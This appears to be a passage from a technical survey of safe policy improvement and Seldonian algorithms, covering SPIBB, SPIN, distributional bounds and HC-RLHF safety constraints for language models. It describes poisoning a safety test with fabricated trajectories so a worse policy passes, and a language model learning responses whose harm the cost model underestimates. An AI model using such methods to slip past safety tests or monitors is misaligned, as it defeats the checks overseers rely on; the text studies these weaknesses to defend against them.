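Across all versions of Daedalus2, the researchers found no errors in gridworld or advertising and an error rate below 0.6% on mountain car. The allowed rate was 5%. However, errors were easy to avoid on these tasks. The initial gridworld policy scored only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so improvements were easy to find, and a test can pass a bad policy only if the search proposes one. The advertising results came from only ten runs. Even if a quarter of all runs contained an error, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten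 runs.

### What "no worse than the baseline" means

In these experiments, ρ− was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and the guarantee is relative to that estimate. If the initial policy's true performance is 0.50 but the estimate is 0.48, a new policy with a performance of 0.49 counts as good even though it is worse than the one it replaces.

Bounding both policies' performance would close this gap. The user computes an upper bound for the old policy and a lower bound for the new one, each with error probability δ/2, and switches only if the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound. The probability that either bound is wrong is at most δ. The old policy's bound is easy to obtain because its own trajectories need no importance weights. If 10,000 of them have an average return of 0.50, the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality gives a 97.5% upper bound of about 0.514. If the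 new policy's 97.5% lower bound is at least 0.514, the user can conclude that it is at least as good as the old one, with an error probability of at most 5% for the whole procedure.

Another solution is to bound the difference directly. If the old policy generated the data, each trajectory gives an estimate of the improvement:

(importance weight − 1) × return.

Where the two policies behave identically, the weight is 1 and the estimate is zero, so most of the noise disappears when the policies are similar. The estimate is never below −1, so adding 1 makes it nonnegative and therefore suitable for the CUT inequality. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), which applies high-confidence policy improvement to teams of AI agents, bounds the improvement with a per-step version of this estimate.

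The definition of safety also does not require the algorithm to improve anything. An algorithm that always answers "No Solution Found" is safe. At δ = 0.05, an algorithm is also safe if it gives this answer 95% of the time and returns a terrible policy otherwise. In the thesis, Thomas replaced the name "high confidence policy improvement" with "safe policy improvement" because the old name wrongly implied that an improvement was likely.

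A policy that passes the test can have much less than a 95% chance of being good. For example, searches on 1,000 data sets might produce 900 bad candidates, which pass 5% of the time, and 100 good ones, which pass 20% of the time. The algorithm would then return 45 bad policies and 20 good ones. About 69% of the returned policies would be bad, even though the algorithm would return a bad policy for only 4.5% of the data sets, which is within the guaranteed limit of 5%.

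These numbers are pessimistic, since the exact test usually passes bad candidates less often than it is allowed to. If good candidates passed 90% of the time, the share of bad policies among those returned would fall to a third. It would fall further if the search found good candidates more often.

### Conservative policy iteration and robust regret

Conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm that Kakade and Langford published in 2002, has a stronger guarantee. It repeatedly collects data under the current policy, computes a new one, and collects more data to decide whether to switch. If the current policy is far enough from optimal, the algorithm will, with high probability, replace it with a better one. The algorithm also specifies in advance how much data to collect.

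However, the algorithm needs an impractical amount of data. Thomas and colleagues calculated that in their gridworld it would need more trajectories than their charts covered, about 1,400, to make even one change. They acknowledged that the original analysis was meant to show how data needs grow with the size of a problem. The algorithm also has to restart the environment from situations drawn from a chosen distribution, which is impossible with a fixed set of old records.

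*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) replaces importance sampling with a model of the environment whose maximum error is known. The method looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the old policy across all environments consistent with the model and its maximum error. Because the method compares both policies in the same environment, the new policy can change decisions where the model is accurate and copy the old policy elsewhere.

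Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so Petrik and colleagues proposed an approximation. It assumes that the model is exact for the old policy's transitions, and it relies on a safety test that always failed when other researchers tried it.

### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

Those researchers, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, built a simpler method, SPIBB. It counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one. SPIBB gives the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best in a model fitted to the data. A looser variant may also reduce the probability of a rarely tried action, but not raise it.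 Their example has four actions in one state:

| Action | Estimated value | Old probability | Enough data? | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but neither version raises its probability, because the estimate may depend on one or two lucky outcomes.

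SPIBB needs the old policy itself, whereas the 2015 algorithm needs only a number for the baseline. In return, it avoids products of importance weights, so its data needs do not grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Its guarantee also allows a loss ζ:

Pr(ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(old policy) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The loss ζ can be very large. It equals an error term, which shrinks as the threshold rises, minus the improvement that the fitted model predicts. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a gridworld with 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20, their formula gives an error term of about 128, which makes the guarantee uninformative because returns can differ by at most 1. The old policy's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6, so the largest possible gain was 0.2. Reducing the error term to 0.2 would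 require a threshold of about eight million records per action in each state.

SPIBB nevertheless did well in experiments. The researchers repeated the gridworld experiment 100,000 times and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. At a threshold of 20, both versions were safe by this measure and came close to optimal on large data sets. The looser version usually did better than the strict one, although it has no proof of safety. The 2015 algorithm was nearly safe but improved the policy less. Its best setting was δ = 0.9, which permits a 90% error rate, so at ordinary confidence levels it was probably too cautious to compete on these data sets.

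In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) confirmed that users generally tune the threshold instead of setting it as the theory requires. They reduced SPIBB's data needs by pooling records from different states known to share the same probabilities. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere. They also removed actions that an optimal policy would never take. Together these steps made SPIBB several orders of magnitude more data-efficient, with the same guarantee.

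SPIBB's proof requires a finite number of states. *Deep SPI* (2025) argues that this family of methods does not carry over to general state spaces, and instead learns a compact model of the environment along with the policy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines SPIBB with a filter that blocks dangerous actions, since a policy with a high average return can still take them.

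### Newer ways to choose and test

Other recent methods keep the 2015 split between choosing and testing but propose candidates that are easier to verify. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) train a policy that can abstain when the evidence is weak, leaving the decision to the old policy. They produce k candidates that abstain to different degrees, test each with error probability δ/k, and return the first whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero. Thomas had suggested testing several candidates this way but had not tried it.

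In simulations with a single treatment decision per person, their method kept its error rate at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than two versions of the 2015 algorithm did, and its improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer records, it did worse than testing the policy with the highest estimated value. Its bounds are approximate because they assume a normal distribution.

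*SNPL* (2025) uses all the data for both choosing and testing a policy instead of splitting it. It adds random noise when narrowing down the candidates, so that no single record influences the choice much, and then widens the bounds to account for the remaining dependence between the choice and the test. If no candidate passes, it returns the old policy. The proof of safety holds only as the amount of data grows without limit.

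The same rule has been applied to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a scoring system picks one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) computes simultaneous lower bounds on the improvement for several values of N and chooses the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it keeps N = 1. These bounds are also guaranteed to hold only asymptotically.

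## What the guarantee assumes, and the step to Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 guarantee holds only if the data meet certain conditions. If the behavior policy never took some of the new policy's actions, the bound becomes looser but stays valid. Violating other conditions can push the bound above the new policy's true performance, with no sign of it in the output.

### Environments that change

The method assumes that all episodes, past and future, come from the same unchanging environment. Thomas gave two examples of how this assumption can fail. A robot wears out, so its motors no longer respond as they did in the recorded episodes. Bacteria become resistant to a drug, so old patient records make the drug look better than it now is. More old data would not help, because the bound would only approach the policy's performance in the past environment. Thomas noted that some assumption of this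 kind is unavoidable, since past data can guide decisions only if the future resembles the past.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a policy's performance changes smoothly over time, rather than staying fixed. Its algorithm, SPIN, uses per-decision importance sampling to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode. It then fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends it to a future episode. To get confidence bounds on this forecast, it randomly flips the signs of the deviations from the curve, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. It does the same for the current policy and switches only if the candidate's lower bound is above the current policy's upper bound.

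SPIN requires each policy's performance to change smoothly, because small changes in the environment can cause large jumps in performance. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100. If each state's transition probabilities shifted by a total of 0.01 between episodes, performance could change by as much as 99, according to a formula Chandak and colleagues derived.

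They tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests change with the seasons. The target error rate was 5%. For comparison, they ran a similar algorithm that assumes no change, as the 2015 methods do:

| Speed of change | Error rate, SPIN | Error rate, no change assumed | Improvement, SPIN | Improvement, no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
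| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The older approach made the most errors when change was slow. Faster change made the returns vary more, which widened the confidence intervals, so the algorithm kept the old policy more often.

SPIN's error rate was slightly above 5% at the two higher speeds, and its guarantee is only asymptotic. The guarantee also does not cover sudden jumps, such as damage to a robot, or changes that the policy's actions cause. Thomas's bacteria probably change in this second way, since heavy use of a drug promotes resistance to it. Thomas and several coauthors addressed changes caused by the policy's actions in 2022, in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-stationary Environments*.

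### Unknown action probabilities

Computing importance weights requires the probability that the behavior policy gave to each action it chose. Software can record these probabilities, but doctors usually cannot state theirs, so an analyst may have to estimate them from the records. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating the probabilities can bias the results and lead to more violations of the safety constraint.

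The bias can be large because errors multiply across steps. In the earlier 20-step example, the behavior policy takes each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the new policy takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the analyst estimates the behavior policy's probabilities as 0.4 and 0.6, the average factor per step is 1.21 instead of 1, and the average weight over 20 steps is about 44. If every episode had a return of 0.02, the estimate would approach 0.88, and the lower bound would too with enough data. If the analyst instead estimated 0.6 and 0.4, the average weight would be 0.07, and the bound would be far too low but still valid.

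An average weight far from 1 is therefore a warning sign, although correct weights can also average far below 1 when episodes are long.

More data will correct the estimated probabilities only if the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. If doctors gave a drug mainly to frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, the analyst would blame the drug for deaths that frailty caused. The best remedy is to record the probabilities when making the decisions. Where that is impossible, analysts can use the model-based bootstrap, but it cannot correct for missing information about patients either.

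### Corrupted records

Medical data often pass through handwritten notes, faulty devices and error-prone software. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas studied how much data corruption a safety test can withstand. They considered the worst case, in which an attacker adds fabricated trajectories to the test data so that a bad policy will pass.

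Their test applied the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality to 1,500 trajectories from either a small gridworld or a diabetes simulator. The new policy performed worse than the old one in both, at 0.728 against 0.797 in the gridworld and 0.145 against 0.218 in the simulator.

With weighted importance sampling, a single fabricated trajectory was enough to get the bad policy accepted, because one very large weight can dominate the weighted average. With ordinary importance sampling, it took 49 fabricated trajectories, about 3% of the data.

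The number was 49 in both tasks because it depends mainly on the inequality. Each fabricated trajectory can add b/n to the average, where b is the largest possible weighted return and n is the number of trajectories. The safety margin here is about 3.1% of b, so the fabricated trajectories cancel it once they exceed 3.1% of the data. Ordinary importance sampling therefore tolerated more fabricated trajectories only because its bound was so loose. With 100 times as much data, the margin would be a tenth as wide, and fabricating about 0.3% of the data would be enough to cancel it.

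Ozisik and Thomas's defense, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the importance weights. The user specifies the largest number of trajectories that might be corrupt and the largest increase, α, that they may cause in the lower bound, and Panacea calculates the cap from these. For 1,500 genuine trajectories, 49 fabricated ones and α = 0.1, the cap is about 3.1. At this α, with ordinary importance sampling, the average bound stayed below the old policy's performance even with 150 fabricated trajectories. With weighted importance sampling and α = 0.01, the attacker needed 65 fabricated trajectories to raise the bound above that performance in the diabetes task, compared with one without Panacea.

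The user has to guess the number of corrupt records, and such a low cap also discards much of the evidence for good policies. To keep the original guarantee, the user must also raise the baseline by α. Under the CUT inequality, one trajectory can already add at most c/n to the average, but the threshold c is chosen to give a high bound, not to resist corruption.

### Average returns and rare disasters

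Even with perfect data, the guarantee covers only the average return. Suppose the current treatment always gives a return of 0.6, while a new one gives 0.7 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest. The new treatment averages 0.665, so with enough data it would pass the test, although one patient in twenty would have the worst possible outcome.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound the whole distribution of returns. They estimate the probability of a return at or below any level ν as

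(1/n) × sum of the importance weights of trajectories with returns ≤ ν.

This is the ordinary estimator with each return replaced by 1 if it is at most ν and by 0 otherwise, so the existing confidence bounds apply. Chandak and colleagues compute bounds at several values of ν, dividing δ among them. Because the probability cannot fall as ν rises, these bounds also constrain it between those values. The resulting band contains the entire true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ.

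The least favorable distribution within the band gives a bound on any other property, such as the median, the variance or the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. In the example, the average of the worst 5% is 0.6 for the current treatment and 0 for the new one. All these bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user can check several properties without dividing δ further.

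To limit the probability of a disaster, a user needs an upper bound on it, but capping large values is safe only for lower bounds. The user can get the upper bound by computing a lower bound on the probability of avoiding the disaster and subtracting it from 1.

The method still needs known action probabilities, and its variance still grows exponentially with the horizon. Rare events also require a lot of data. Even without importance weights, showing at 95% confidence that a disaster has a probability below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 disaster-free episodes. For single decisions, Waudby-Smith and colleagues constructed similar bands that remain valid however long the user keeps collecting data.

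### Rewards that miss what people want

A policy can also earn a higher return by doing something its designers never wanted. Thomas raised this objection in the thesis, citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1964 that a goal-seeking machine gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who repeated the warning in 2014.

Suppose the reward for an insulin-dosing policy penalizes any departure from the ideal blood sugar level. A policy that gives more insulin might prevent many moderately high readings but cause a few dangerously low ones. Its return could rise, and the 2015 test would correctly certify the improvement.

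In 2015, the only specific remedy Thomas knew of was adjusting the reward by trial and error. But trial and error exposes the problem only after the policy has misbehaved, which a safety guarantee is supposed to prevent.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, proposed stating limits on behavior separately from the goal. The user writes one or more constraint functions g₁, g₂ and so on, which are positive when a solution behaves in an undesirable way. The user also chooses an error probability δᵢ for each. The algorithm must then satisfy, for every constraint,

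Pr(gᵢ(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ.

They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The answer "No Solution Found" counts as satisfying every constraint.

The 2015 guarantee is the case with a single constraint,

g(π) = ρ− − ρ(π),

which is at most zero exactly when the policy's performance reaches the baseline. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a preprint by four of the paper's six authors, describes the 2015 work as a special case in this way. It adds that the earlier work had overlooked the need for such constraints outside reinforcement learning.

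Candidate selection, the held-out safety test and the option to return nothing carry over from the 2015 method. The test now computes an upper bound on each gᵢ, and the candidate passes only if every bound is at most zero. A candidate that violates a constraint can pass only if the bound for that constraint is wrong, so adding other constraints does not raise the error rate for that constraint. However, the probability of violating at least one constraint can be as high as the sum of the δᵢ.

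The framework also applies to algorithms that make predictions instead of sequences of decisions. UMass Amherst describes how Thomas and colleagues used data from 43,303 students to predict university grades from entrance exam scores. A university that used such predictions to filter applications could require that they not be systematically too low for one group of applicants.

In reinforcement learning, the main example is diabetes treatment. Thomas told UMass Amherst that a user could define undesirable behavior as dangerously low blood sugar, while the algorithm tries to improve overall blood sugar control. An insulin pump calculates the dose before a meal from two settings. The algorithm searches for a better probability distribution over these settings instead of choosing each dose separately. Ozisik and Thomas used the same formulation in their diabetes tests, with one setting between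 5 and 50 and the other between 1 and 31. Each episode then contains one random choice of settings, so the importance weight is a single ratio rather than a product of ratios over the day's doses.

Suppose a patient's blood sugar is too low 3% of the time under the current policy. The user can define g as the share of time it is too low under the new policy, minus 0.03. If the 95% lower bound on the share of time it is not too low is 0.975, then the upper bound on the share of time it is too low is 0.025. The upper bound on g is therefore 0.025 − 0.03 = −0.005, and the new policy passes.

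A penalty in the reward would be harder to set correctly than a constraint. The user would have to decide how many high blood sugar readings are as bad as one low reading, and a small mistake could favor a policy that reduces high readings but causes dangerous lows. With a constraint, the user only has to say how much low blood sugar is acceptable.

Someone must still write the constraints, and the data must include a measure of each one. A limit on low blood sugar does not prevent a side effect that nobody anticipated or recorded, so Wiener's objection still applies to whatever the user leaves out. Constraints help most with harms that people can name and measure but find hard to weigh against other goals.

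### Training language models

For language models, harm is difficult to write as a formula. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use a constraint learned from people's judgments. Thomas is one of the coauthors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well with it. Their method, HC-RLHF, learns a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. The constraint is

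g = average cost of the model's responses − τ,

where τ is the highest average cost the user will accept.

Training maximizes the reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below τ. The trained model then answers held-out prompts, and the cost model scores its responses. The algorithm returns the trained model only if a Student's t upper bound on the average cost is at most τ. The trained model can generate new responses for the test, so the method needs no importance weights and avoids the problem of long horizons.

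Because the test uses Student's t, the guarantee is only approximate. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if users reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

The HC-RLHF experiment tested the guarantee on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with τ = 0 and an allowed error rate of 10%. In 30 trials with 1,000 training prompts each, HC-RLHF never returned a model that violated the constraint. An algorithm that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of no violations in 30 trials. But every candidate was safe and passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

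A second experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test. HC-RLHF met the constraint at all five thresholds from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. Each result came from a single run.

Both experiments used the learned cost model to decide what was safe. A language model may learn to write responses whose harm the cost model underestimates, and the safety test would not detect this because it uses the same cost model. Testing on held-out prompts protects against overfitting to the training prompts, but not against errors in the cost model.

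The meaning of zero cost is also uncertain. The cost model learns only which of two responses is more harmful, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful and harmless responses apart, but HC-RLHF leaves them out. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people would find the responses harmless. The average can also be low when a few responses are very harmful. If 99 responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 100, the average is still about −4.

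In a comparison that did not use the cost model, an OpenAI model judged responses to 100 new prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF version of Llama less harmful than the Safe RLHF version on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. It rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. These results give some independent evidence that the training improved the responses, but the statistical guarantee still does not cover human judgments of harm.

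*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the expected risk instead of the probability that the risk exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 5%. An algorithm that returned a policy with a 50% risk for one data set in ten, and a policy with no risk otherwise, would meet the limit on average. A Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 could not do this, because it may exceed the limit for at most one data set in twenty. However, its guarantee does not restrict how high the risk is in those cases, so its expected risk could be higher than 5%.

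The 2026 method can also make an existing model safe to use, even one that another company trained, by rejecting some of its outputs. A Seldonian safety test could check such a model but would offer no way to correct it if it failed.
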